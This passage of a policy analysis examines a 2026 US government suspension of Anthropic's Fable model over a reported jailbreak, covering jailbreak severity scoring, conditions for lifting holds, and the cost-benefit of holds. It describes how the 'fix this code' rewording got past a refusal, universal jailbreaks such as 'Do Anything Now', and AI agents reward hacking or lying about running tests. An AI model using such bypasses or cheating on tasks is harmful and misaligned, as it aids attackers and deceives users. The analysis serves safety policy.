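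That exception fits the June order only in part. Warning Anthropic about the jailbreak would not have helped attackers, but the public could have kept using Fable while the company prepared its reply. If the jailbreak was as serious as Sacks said, that risk could justify switching the model off first, but the urgency largely ended once it was off. Officials could then have put their evidence in writing within days. Secrecy would have been a weak excuse for not doing so, since the Pentagon had earlier cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work.

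The supply-chain case shows why a chance to reply matters. The Pentagon's main fear rested on a misunderstanding of how Anthropic delivers its models, which the company could have corrected in a letter. But the D.C. Circuit panel rejected Anthropic's due process claim, and trial judges in Washington, where Legion sued, must follow that court's rulings. A developer facing a future hold cannot count on the Constitution for notice and reasons, so Congress would need to require them by statute.

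The statute would also need published criteria. CAISI already tests frontier models, but Hoefer points out that no public standard links its findings to particular restrictions. Just Security suggests that Commerce could at least explain the threat, what a company must do to remove it, and whether other models are likely to share the weakness. Officials can say how severe a jailbreak must be to warrant restrictions without describing how to perform one, which should ease any worry that published criteria would help attackers.

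Writing a public rule doesn't have to be slow, either. A Commerce rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips went on public view on November 16 and took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

If a hold expired on a fixed date, officials would have to justify renewing it. Lutnick's letter instead applied "until further notice", so Anthropic had to persuade officials to end the suspension. With a deadline, a slow agency might let a dangerous model return, but it could avoid that by presenting its evidence on time.

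Someone independent of the officials should also be able to review the order. The Export Control Reform Act makes this difficult by exempting decisions made under it from the usual law on judicial review of agencies. A company can still argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers, but judges tend to defer to the government on national security. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the Pentagon's designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during an armed conflict. Shutting down a public model affects far more people, so a court might decide differently.

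Ordinary courts may be too slow in any case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic filed its emergency motion on March 11 and the court refused it 28 days later. Even on an expedited schedule, the full decision came 200 days after the company first petitioned the court. The June suspension lasted 18 days, so a court working at that pace would not have ruled on even an emergency request before the suspension ended. A reviewer would have to rule within days to help a suspended developer or its customers.

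## Whether a jailbreak can be fixed, and what should end a hold

A reviewer ruling on a suspension within days would first need to know what counts as a fix. In June the government's side gave two answers. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks wanted the jailbreak that Amazon had reported to be fixed. In later talks, according to press accounts, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. Anthropic met the first demand in under three weeks, but no developer has met the second.

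### Why blocking one technique is easier than blocking them all

Once a developer knows a jailbreak technique, its engineers can write thousands of examples, train a classifier on them, and count how many new examples still get through. They can't do this for techniques that nobody has invented yet. As CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) explains, a model learns from its training data which requests to answer and which to refuse. Better data makes it more accurate, but no model generalises perfectly, so it will always answer some dangerous requests. Classifiers learn the same way and have the same weakness.

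In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. His proof extends Gödel's incompleteness theorems on the limits of formal mathematical systems. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains the intuition: people can phrase the same request in endless ways, and a finite set of rules cannot cover them all. Vassilev's institute is part of the Commerce Department, so if officials there really were demanding unbreakable guardrails that month, they were demanding something a scientist in their own department had proved impossible.

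The proof shows that a gap exists, but not how long an attacker would need to find it or what they would gain. A developer can still make jailbreaks take more time and effort to find, and limit what each one unlocks.

### The safety margin

The damage from a jailbreak depends on which requests it unblocks. In early July Anthropic published a list of what Fable's cybersecurity classifiers are meant to stop, in four groups:

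- Prohibited uses, such as ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems, help attackers far more than defenders. The classifiers should block all of them.
- High-risk dual uses include writing exploits and breaking into networks. Professional testers do this work with permission and criminals do it without. Anthropic blocks it until it has better ways to limit access to legitimate users.
- Low-risk dual uses include finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large share.
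- Benign uses include debugging, repairing known flaws and analysing logs. When the classifiers block these, it is usually by mistake.

The safety margin is the set of low-risk and benign requests that the classifiers block anyway. Because of this margin, a slightly unusual attack that gets just past the classifiers will probably reach only something harmless. Anthropic calls such a bypass a minor jailbreak and put every Fable jailbreak reported by June 30 in that category.

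A narrow harmful jailbreak gets through the margin and unblocks one dangerous behaviour. Anthropic usually rates these low to moderate in severity because an attacker can do only one thing with them. CNAS defines a universal jailbreak as one in which the same added text works on many different requests, sometimes in unrelated fields. The early ChatGPT jailbreak "Do Anything Now" worked for hacking, weapons and sexual content.

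Anthropic's description of the Amazon finding as minor fits most of what the researchers obtained, since other models could find the same vulnerabilities, but it fits the exploit code less well. Anthropic's list makes an exception for vulnerabilities that other models can find, but not for writing exploits, which it places in the high-risk group. By the company's own categories, the bypass therefore seems to have gone slightly beyond the margin once, even if a cheap model could have written the code.

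Developers can also change the margin at any time. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that the company has updated Fable's biology classifier to block many fewer benign requests than at launch. That was probably good for biologists, but an official who lifts a hold because the margin is wide should ask whether the developer may narrow it the following month.

### What the June repair did

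Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The company says the model may still answer in a very small fraction of cases, but without enough detail to help an attacker.

Blocking 99% of attempts is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But repeated attempts also give Anthropic's monitoring more chances to detect the attacker. So 99% is a good result if Anthropic is right about the answers that get through and its other defences work, but it would be a poor one for a classifier working alone.

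Requests that the classifier blocks still go to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models Anthropic said could reproduce everything in Amazon's report. The repair restored the boundary around Fable, as Sacks had asked, but it probably did very little to reduce what an attacker could do.

The repair also made the model worse for ordinary users, because the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how much more often, but even a low error rate matters when attacks are rare. Suppose one coding request in 10,000 is an attack and the classifier wrongly blocks one harmless request in 200. It would then block about 50 harmless requests for every attack.

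If officials judged a repair only by the attacks it blocked, a developer could pass by making its model refuse nearly everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index in December that avoids this problem by scoring models jointly on refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The index also tests whether refusals hold up under common attacks. A condition for ending a hold could similarly cap the share of harmless requests a model refuses.

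Anthropic says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, tested Fable's original and repaired safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber reports that CAISI also verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic attributes only the general verdict to CAISI.

That verdict is awkward for the government because it also covers the old safeguards. Commerce had suspended Fable over safeguards that the department's own testers considered extraordinarily strong. Both judgments could be right if the safeguards were strong overall but had one serious defect. In that case, the government can't decide whether to end a hold by judging the safeguards' overall strength.

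### How long safeguards last under attack

In January 2026 Anthropic reported that testers had made 198,000 attempts to get past one of its defensive methods, over more than 1,700 hours, and had found narrow jailbreaks but no universal one. The next month the UK's AI Security Institute developed a stronger automated way to search for jailbreaks in models that an attacker can reach only through a company's service. CNAS says this method began "a new era of easier jailbreak discovery".

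The institute's later results support that. In April its testers found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. They found a jailbreak for Fable that worked in single exchanges within hours, but needed days to extend it to longer agentic tasks. CNAS, which takes the Fable result from Anthropic's model card, does not call that jailbreak universal, so the result is consistent with Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal one before launch.

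Hours of testing are therefore a poor unit for a legal standard. An hour of testing in March, with the new method, could accomplish what would have taken many hours in January, and a skilled team with access to a model's developers can do more in an hour than an amateur can.

The dollar cost of an attack may be a better measure, because it falls directly when attackers find a cheaper method. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It tested four models under identical conditions in July. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that less than $300 was enough to break either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the safeguards on Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the same tests. Differences that large suggest that developers partly choose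 how well their models resist attack. FAR.AI also proposes a minimum standard consisting only of defences that some developers already use, so other developers would find it hard to argue that the standard is impossible to meet.

A third measure is the chance that one attempt succeeds. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by an AI security company, put this at 1.4% for chemical-weapons requests to GPT-6.2 Astra in November and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. A few percentage points make a large difference. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 tries on Astra and about 12 on Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from their failures.

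### A scale for severity

Anthropic's July post also included a draft of the severity standard it had promised, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10. The CJS scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

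Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score of 4 is for output that matches a domain expert's work, or greatly speeds up an expert, and could do severe harm. Unreliable output scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to tell the good answers from the bad.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
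- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is public gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

The assessors then add up the four scores to get a level. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, mentions two of Anthropic's worked examples. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, and a database attack that common tutorials already teach rates CJS-0.

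A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. For any other jailbreak, the formula sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise if they think it understates the danger, for example because nobody can repair the flaw soon.

#### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates the first rule with Log4Shell, a critical flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. If a jailbreak had led a model to find Log4Shell that month, before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. A jailbreak that led a model to find the same flaw today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw and the capability gain is therefore zero.

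The example also shows why the scale needs a floor that assessors can raise. A technique that found only Log4Shell would score no points for breadth, so its total could be low even though the flaw put a huge number of computers at risk. Anthropic lists a new, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software as one reason to raise a level.

A moving baseline is reasonable but makes any legal threshold unstable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) warned in February that what counts as an advanced capability today may become commonplace defensive practice. The baseline also includes other companies' models, so a competitor that releases a model with the same ability but no safeguards lowers the score of everyone else's jailbreaks.

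#### Scoring the June report

Neither side published a CJS score for Amazon's finding, but their public statements imply very different ones.

| | On Anthropic's account | On the government's account |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, because weaker models could do the same | High, because the bypass opened the way to Mythos's hacking abilities |
| Breadth | Not scored | Above 0, since it exposed several vulnerabilities; high if it also worked for other kinds of attack |
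| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | High, if ordinary questions were enough |
| Discoverability | Not scored | 0 if the technique stayed confidential; high if anyone could stumble on it |
| Result | CJS-0 | Above CJS-0, by an amount that depends on evidence officials never published |

Nearly the whole dispute is about capability gain. Katie Moussouris, who had judged the research to be ordinary defensive work, told Axios that Amazon's researchers had asked questions "normal defenders would ask". This is a common defence of Anthropic, but it would count against the company if the capability gain score were above zero, meaning that ordinary questions could also produce something dangerous. An attacker would then need little skill to find and use the technique, and the last two scores would go up.

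The draft measures what a successful jailbreak gives an attacker, which favours Anthropic's approach of judging a jailbreak by its results, but a few days of testing show only the minimum a technique can do. A finding of no capability gain is convincing only after someone has tried the technique on harder tasks that weaker models fail. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it and test it on other developers' models. If officials had done this in June and published the result, the argument over capability gain might have been short.

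#### Who drafted it

Anthropic wrote the draft with help from the partners it had named in June, most of which sell AI models or depend on them. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a similar rating system in November. The Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the companies that a severity threshold would bind are writing both versions.

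The draft is not obviously lenient. It lets assessors raise a score but never lower it, a rule that a company trying to protect itself would be unlikely to choose. Bias is more likely to enter through the zero rule, because the developer has the best access to its own model and a strong interest in finding that other models can do the same. Anthropic also leaves open who may raise a score, and whether they can raise one that the zero rule has already settled.

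Outside testers already complain about this kind of control. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Gleave, and his co-authors write that developers listen to reports but contest their severity, set their own timetable for repairs and do not guarantee that they will act. Resilient Cyber compares the arrangement to software vendors rating their own vulnerabilities and would prefer that a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, host the scale. Resilient Cyber's author helped to found OWASP's own AI scoring project, whose founding members also include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Moving the scale there would reduce the companies' influence but not remove it.

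CNAS would have government assess severity instead, on four axes. Three roughly match Anthropic's. The fourth, depth, is whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a long conversation or extended work as an agent. Depth is a useful addition because a model that will plan and carry out an attack over several hours is more dangerous than one that answers a single question.

Experience with CVSS is also a reason not to tie holds too closely to a number. For years, US agencies had to fix software flaws by deadlines based mainly on CVSS scores, although the scores leave out whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and whether the affected machine is exposed. The government has replaced that policy with a decision process that considers such facts. Resilient Cyber expects the same problem with jailbreaks, because the same technique is far more dangerous in a model that controls a company's servers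 than in a customer-service chatbot.

### Four conditions for lifting a hold

Officials could choose among at least four lifting conditions, and each would let some dangerous models through and keep some others off the market.

| Lifting condition | What it would let through | What it would block for good |
|---|---|---|
| No known jailbreak | Weakly protected models that few people have tested | Any model that skilled people keep testing |
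| The reported jailbreak blocked | Models with other jailbreaks, including close variants | Very little, unless the developer cannot or will not repair the model |
| Severity below a threshold | Mild jailbreaks, and dangerous help that is already available elsewhere | Models with a severe flaw that nobody can repair, at least until other tools catch up |
| A set amount of expert testing without a universal jailbreak | Narrow jailbreaks, and universal ones that take longer to find | Models whose safeguards keep failing within the set amount |

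Requiring that a model have **no known jailbreak** before release would work badly, though it sounds like the safest condition. Anthropic disclosed the UK institute's jailbreak in Fable's model card, so Fable could not have launched until the company had fixed it, and then each new one that testers found. Anthropic now invites researchers to submit jailbreaks through the bug-reporting platform HackerOne, and under this condition every valid submission would keep its product off the market. The condition would penalise the companies that look hardest for faults, while a developer that discouraged testing could release an untested model with no real protection.

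A hold could end once the developer blocks the reported jailbreak. Anthropic satisfied this condition in June, and testers can check it quickly. But it is hard to decide how much counts as "the reported jailbreak". If testers retry only the original wording, a trivial patch will pass, so they need variants the developer has not seen and a required success rate. Even then, someone may find an unrelated jailbreak the next day, and a company that goes through several holds may end up with a model that refuses a lot of legitimate work.

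Some developers would still fail the condition. *Security Stress Test* (2026) describes FAR.AI's evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in which low-skill attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. A public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor still worked without changes. A hold that required public jailbreaks to be blocked would have made DeepSeek fix at least that one before releasing the model.

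A hold could end when the jailbreak's **severity falls below a threshold**. Officials could then ignore trivial findings, which would have mattered in June if Anthropic's account was right. But because the baseline moves, a hold could also end without any repair. If a model is suspended at CJS-3 and competitors release models with the same ability six months later, its score may fall to zero even though its safeguards haven't changed. The condition is also stricter on the most capable model, since the same jailbreak helps an attacker more there than on a weaker one. That is defensible on safety grounds, though the leading developer will see it as a penalty for being ahead. Because the CJS scale covers only hacking, a jailbreak for biological weapons would need another scale.

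**Expert testing without a universal jailbreak.** This condition rewards developers for making attacks harder. GPT-5.5 would have failed after six hours, and OpenAI would have had to improve its safeguards and restart the testing. But a model that passes could still be jailbroken often after release. If testers found universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate, 1,700 hours without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a rate higher than about one every 570 hours. At a rate just under that limit, outsiders as skilled as the testers who together spent 1,000 hours a day on the model would still find nearly two a day. Most outsiders are less skilled than the testers, though there are many more of them.

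The condition also doesn't cover narrow jailbreaks, even one that exposes a vulnerability as serious as Log4Shell. Officials would have to keep updating the required methods, because a model that passed under the old methods in January might have failed under newer ones in February.

The second condition best suits a suspension over one reported jailbreak, provided that testers outside the company choose the variants and check for false alarms. It gives the developer a task it can finish, and it addresses the reason for the hold. A severity threshold is more useful for deciding whether to impose a hold. Had one applied, Commerce would have had to say what Fable gave an attacker that other models did not. The expert-testing condition suits a check before launch, when the developer has no particular report to answer and a few more weeks of testing do not take a product away from anyone.

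### When the defect is the model's own conduct

All four conditions assume an attacker. They need substantial changes if the defect is that a model deceives its users or exceeds its permissions, because ordinary use can then cause harm.

Gray Swan measures one such defect, reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. Across 25 scenarios, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. Unlike jailbreaks, which only people trying to misuse a model run into, cheating can affect anyone who gives an agent work. If the same rate held in everyday use, the agent would cheat on 80,000 of every million tasks, though many of these cases would probably be harmless.

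Capability gain has no clear meaning here because there is no attacker whose existing tools could serve as a baseline. Severity depends instead on what the model has access to. A coding agent that lies about whether it ran a test wastes a programmer's time, but the same behavior in an agent that manages hospital records could injure someone.

Blocking the reported behaviour is weak evidence that the defect has been repaired. A developer can train a model not to repeat a particular lie, but the model may still lie about something else, or may behave well only in situations that resemble the test. Testers would need scenarios the developer has never seen, and even those give limited assurance if the model can recognise a test.

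An official could instead require the model to do no worse than the one it replaces. GPT-6.1 Astra failed that comparison before OpenAI cancelled its release. Developers can meet this condition, and testers can check it with hidden scenarios, but it allows any faults the older model has. It could also be too lenient if the new model takes many more actions on its own, because it could then cause more harm even with a lower rate of misconduct.

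Officials could also lift a hold in part. They might let a model answer questions but bar it from acting on other systems, then relax that limit as evidence from real use accumulates. This depends on close monitoring after release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats such monitoring, along with testing before release, as part of protecting against misalignment. The developer would collect most of the evidence from real use, so officials would need access to its monitoring records before relying on that evidence to widen the model's permissions.

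## Whether a hold lowers risk when similar models are available

A hold with a sensible condition for lifting it may still make nobody safer, because attackers who lose access to one model can switch to another. Whether the hold is worthwhile depends on how much attackers lose by switching and how much everyone else loses while it lasts.

### A simple test

Let h be the expected harm per day if the flawed model stays on sale, a the share of that harm attackers could cause with other models anyway, and b the benefit legitimate users lose each day the model is off. A hold prevents only the harm that attackers can't cause by other means, so it pays while

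h(1 − a) > b.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that h is $10 million and b is $4 million.

| Share of the harm attackers could cause anyway (a) | Harm the hold prevents per day | Benefit lost per day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | $4 million | The hold pays |
| 0.6 | $4 million | $4 million | Break-even |
| 0.9 | $1 million | $4 million | The hold does more harm than good |

The break-even share is 1 − b/h. If h were $100 million, the share would rise to 0.96, so holding a very dangerous model can be worthwhile even when attackers have good substitutes.

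Nobody has measured these quantities for a real model. The test still helps people find where they disagree, because two people who agree on h and b can reach opposite conclusions if one thinks a is 0.5 and the other 0.7.

Substitutes also reduce b. If customers can switch to Claude Opus 4.8 and barely notice, they lose little from a suspension. A developer that says other models can do everything its model does will therefore struggle to argue that customers can't manage without it. Both claims can be true only if the model is better than its substitutes at ordinary work but not at whatever the jailbreak exposed.

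### What the test leaves out

An expected harm of $10 million a day could come from steady small thefts, or from a 1 in 100,000 daily chance of a $1 trillion disaster. Such a disaster would happen about once in 270 years on average, so a few days without incident after launch are almost no evidence about its likelihood. Attackers may also find such a disaster much harder to cause with a weaker model.

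Suppose $2 million of the daily harm comes from routine crime, 90% of which attackers could commit with other models, and $8 million comes from the risk of catastrophe, 30% of which would remain without the flawed model. The hold then prevents $5.8 million of harm a day, more than the $4 million it costs. An official who compared models only on routine tasks and applied the 90% figure to all the harm would estimate that the hold prevents only $1 million a day, and would lift it.

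A hold's effect on defenders should be counted separately from other lost benefits. Without their best tool, defenders repair flaws more slowly, including flaws that attackers find with other models, so a hold can increase harm from models it doesn't cover. When Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, needed help investigating a breach that involved OpenAI's models, the guardrails on US frontier models blocked its requests. The company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Guardrails caused that problem, but a suspension could leave a defender in the same position.

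The daily cost is also highest just after a sudden suspension, when businesses that built products on the model have no replacement ready, and it falls as they switch. Their contracts may not help much. Lawyers at Spencer Fane note that the 18-day suspension was longer than the outages service credits typically cover, but shorter than those that might let a customer terminate. A hold before launch avoids most of this cost.

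Finally, a hold can change what developers release later. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios that officials had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". Other experts warned that developers might remove abilities defenders already use. But the prospect of a hold also gives developers a reason to test their safeguards harder before launch, and they are more likely to do so if they know what triggers a hold. In June they did not know, so it was safer to remove anything that might alarm officials.

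### What the security experts disputed

Stamos organised an open letter asking the administration to reverse the June order. More than 80 security leaders signed it within days, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, and nearly 150 had signed by June 16. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) lists Sophos' chief executive, Joe Levy, and the computer scientist Paul Vixie among them. The signatories wrote that the order had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it".

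In the test's terms, they were arguing that *a* was close to 1. They accepted that Mythos-class models were good at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but said the models were "not uniquely good" at it. They wrote in the letter that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet models, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could do what Amazon had reported. Anthropic's comparison tests later supported this claim.

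*'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) describes the simple technique, as recounted by Katie Moussouris, who had reviewed Amazon's research and also signed the letter. Fable refused when Amazon's researchers asked it to review code with known vulnerabilities for security issues. When they asked it to "fix this code", it wrote patches, which the researchers turned by hand into scripts that tested them. The model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for weaknesses. Moussouris concluded that nobody could meaningfully fix this without making the model worse for defenders. The extra false alarms from Anthropic's repair partly support her conclusion.

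Stamos also argued that Fable was much less dangerous than officials feared. He told Axios that only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous attack. He said nobody could give Fable the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and tell it to find every security bug, and Amazon had not claimed otherwise. But the difference between Fable and the Mythos models depends on Fable's safeguards, which Amazon's researchers had just bypassed.

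Later in June, Stamos told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). He works for an AI security company, and many of the signatories had just lost a tool they used. They were well placed to judge that loss and what other models could do, but less able to rule out a worse use of the bypass that nobody had yet tried.

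Sources told Axios that Amazon's report showed access to parts of Mythos that posed a national security threat. According to AInauten's *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks*, WIRED reported that officials feared Fable could expose blocked abilities in chemistry and biology as well as hacking, and that the National Security Agency had found ways to disable some safeguards. If the agency found more than Amazon did, a comparison with similar models based on Amazon's report would understate the danger, but officials published nothing that would let outsiders check.

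The model's full ability was far greater than anything in Amazon's report. Kahn notes that Mythos was the first model to complete both simulated networks that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses to test hacking. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security patches, and it built working attacks from eight of them without human help. It also used 21 patches for the core of Windows to build eight attacks that each gave complete control of the machine. Anthropic's public models could also build attacks with their safeguards off, but fewer than Mythos Preview.

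Even a small chance that the bypass exposes that ability can justify a hold. Suppose that h is $1 million and a is 0.9 if the bypass yields only what Amazon saw, and that h is $100 million and a is 0.5 if it opens up Mythos's abilities. A hold then prevents $100,000 of harm a day in the first case and $50 million a day in the second. With b still at $4 million, a hold is worthwhile if the chance of the second case is more than about 8%.

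This reasoning supports a short hold while testers try the technique on harder tasks. If they get nothing more from it, the probability falls and the hold should end. At $4 million a day, a three-day hold for testing would cost $12 million, and one as long as the 18-day June suspension would cost $72 million.

Attackers may also have been able to get similar abilities from GPT-5.5, which the June order did not cover. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists GPT-5.5 alongside Mythos Preview as showing some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen. AISI's testers had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in April. Unless OpenAI had fixed it well, *a* could have been high even for the abilities officials feared most.

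### How long before open-weight models catch up

*a* rises over time as other developers catch up. An American hold can't recall weights that a Chinese company has published, and the US pre-release review reportedly doesn't cover open models. How much protection a hold gives therefore depends on how far the best open models trail the held model.

In July, AISI reported tests of two leading Chinese open-weight models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also tested the models on whole attacks against simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a company that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in these attacks as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI put the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for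 models released in the first nine months of 2025.

On the shorter tasks, the US testing body CAISI (2026) also matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to that of Opus 4.6, but it judged the model "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". In October, the research group Epoch AI placed GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking (*Open-weight models*).

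Epoch's October figure suggests that a gap in hacking ability remained, though some people thought the gap had nearly vanished. In July the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked above Opus 4.8 on the Arena leaderboard, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. But Arena ranks models by users' preferences among chatbot answers, which are a poor measure of hacking ability.

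The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* puts the general lag at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. One plausible reason is that developers can tune their models to tests they can see. AISI also warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so Mythos-level hacking could take longer than six months to spread.

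Suppose the gap takes 180 days to close, and a rises evenly from 0 to 1 over that time. In the original example, where the break-even share is 0.6, the hold is worthwhile for 108 days. That falls to 36 days if attackers can already cause half the harm with other models. A national hold therefore stops being worthwhile before the gap closes. Once the gap has closed, the hold keeps the public from using an American product while attackers use a foreign one.

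Attackers may switch to open-weight models even sooner than one would expect from ability scores. By running a model on their own computers, they avoid the classifiers and Anthropic monitoring that they would have to evade when jailbreaking Fable. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again. Cost would not stop attackers from switching either, since AISI estimated that a long simulated attack, at advertised prices, cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

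A hold might also lengthen the gap, because foreign laboratories can't distil a model that is switched off. If distillation explains much of their progress, holding the strongest model slows them too, though nobody has published a good estimate of how much.

The June suspension was short enough that the months-long gap does not count against it. A stronger objection is that substitutes, such as Kimi K2.7, already existed.

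### Time to patch

Even a temporary lead helps if defenders use it to fix their software. AISI calls the gap "preparation time" for defenders who have access to the most capable closed models. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April for this reason, and the results at Mozilla are encouraging. Mozilla wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". It fixed 423 Firefox security bugs that month, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

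Restricted access deserves only part of the credit. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the change to more capable models and to Mozilla's better techniques for directing them and filtering out false reports. Still, Mozilla removed hundreds of weaknesses before the public had a model of this class.

Publishing a fix creates a new danger, because attackers can study it to work out the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A hold therefore has to last long enough for programmers to write fixes and for users to install them. Hospitals may need months to update their equipment, even though a browser can update itself quickly.

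Defenders also need access to the model during the hold. The June order didn't allow this until June 26, when Commerce let selected American institutions use Mythos 5 again.

Z.ai gave defenders a much shorter head start in August. It withheld GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, then published them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A US hold could have kept an American model of similar ability from the public for longer, but it could not have delayed Z.ai's release.

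## Whether approval rules have entrenched incumbents in other industries

A hold can reduce risk and still do lasting damage if the rules behind it keep new competitors out of the market. The history of AI model approval is too short to test this, but regulators have been approving drugs, medical devices and aircraft for decades, and economists have studied how small firms fared when the rules became stricter or looser.

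### Drug companies after 1962

The 1962 drug law, which Congress passed after thalidomide had caused birth defects in Europe, gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) longer to review a drug. It also required companies, which already had to show that a drug was safe, to prove that it worked, in trials that the agency could change or stop.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new chemical formulas a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many would have appeared without the 1962 law, he used data from 1948 to 1962 to fit an equation that predicted the number of new drugs from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. For the years after 1962, the equation predicted about 41 a year, so he attributed the entire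 drop to the law.

Fifteen years of data is a weak basis for that forecast, and the equation can't separate the law's effect from the effects of other changes around 1962. Critics, including the FDA, raised this problem. One rival explanation was that drug companies had already made the easy discoveries. In 1977 Grabowski and Vernon responded in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* by comparing the United States with Britain, where controls were much lighter. If easy discoveries were running out, both countries should have been affected alike. The research spending needed to produce a new drug rose in both, but it rose faster in the United States, and they estimated that stricter regulation by itself had roughly doubled the American cost.

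Fewer new drugs would be a good result if the missing ones were useless, so Peltzman used sales data to check whether they were. If exaggerated claims had fooled doctors before 1962, demand for those drugs should have fallen as doctors gained experience with them, but it barely fell. He estimated the net loss to patients as equivalent to a 5–10% tax on their drug purchases. That estimate excludes unusually harmful and unusually beneficial drugs, which matter most for a comparison with AI, though he reported that a separate analysis of them made the loss larger.

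Peltzman mainly studied the number of drugs, and he doubted that the law worked as a hidden cartel for drug makers. Grabowski and Vernon looked at which companies the new drugs came from, and measured innovation by a new drug's sales in its first three full years on the market.

| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs with new chemical formulas | 233 | 93 | 76 |
| Firms that introduced at least one | 51 | 34 | 23 |
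| Four largest firms' share of innovation | 24.0% | 25.0% | 48.7% |
| Four largest firms' share of all drug sales | 26.5% | 24.0% | 26.1% |

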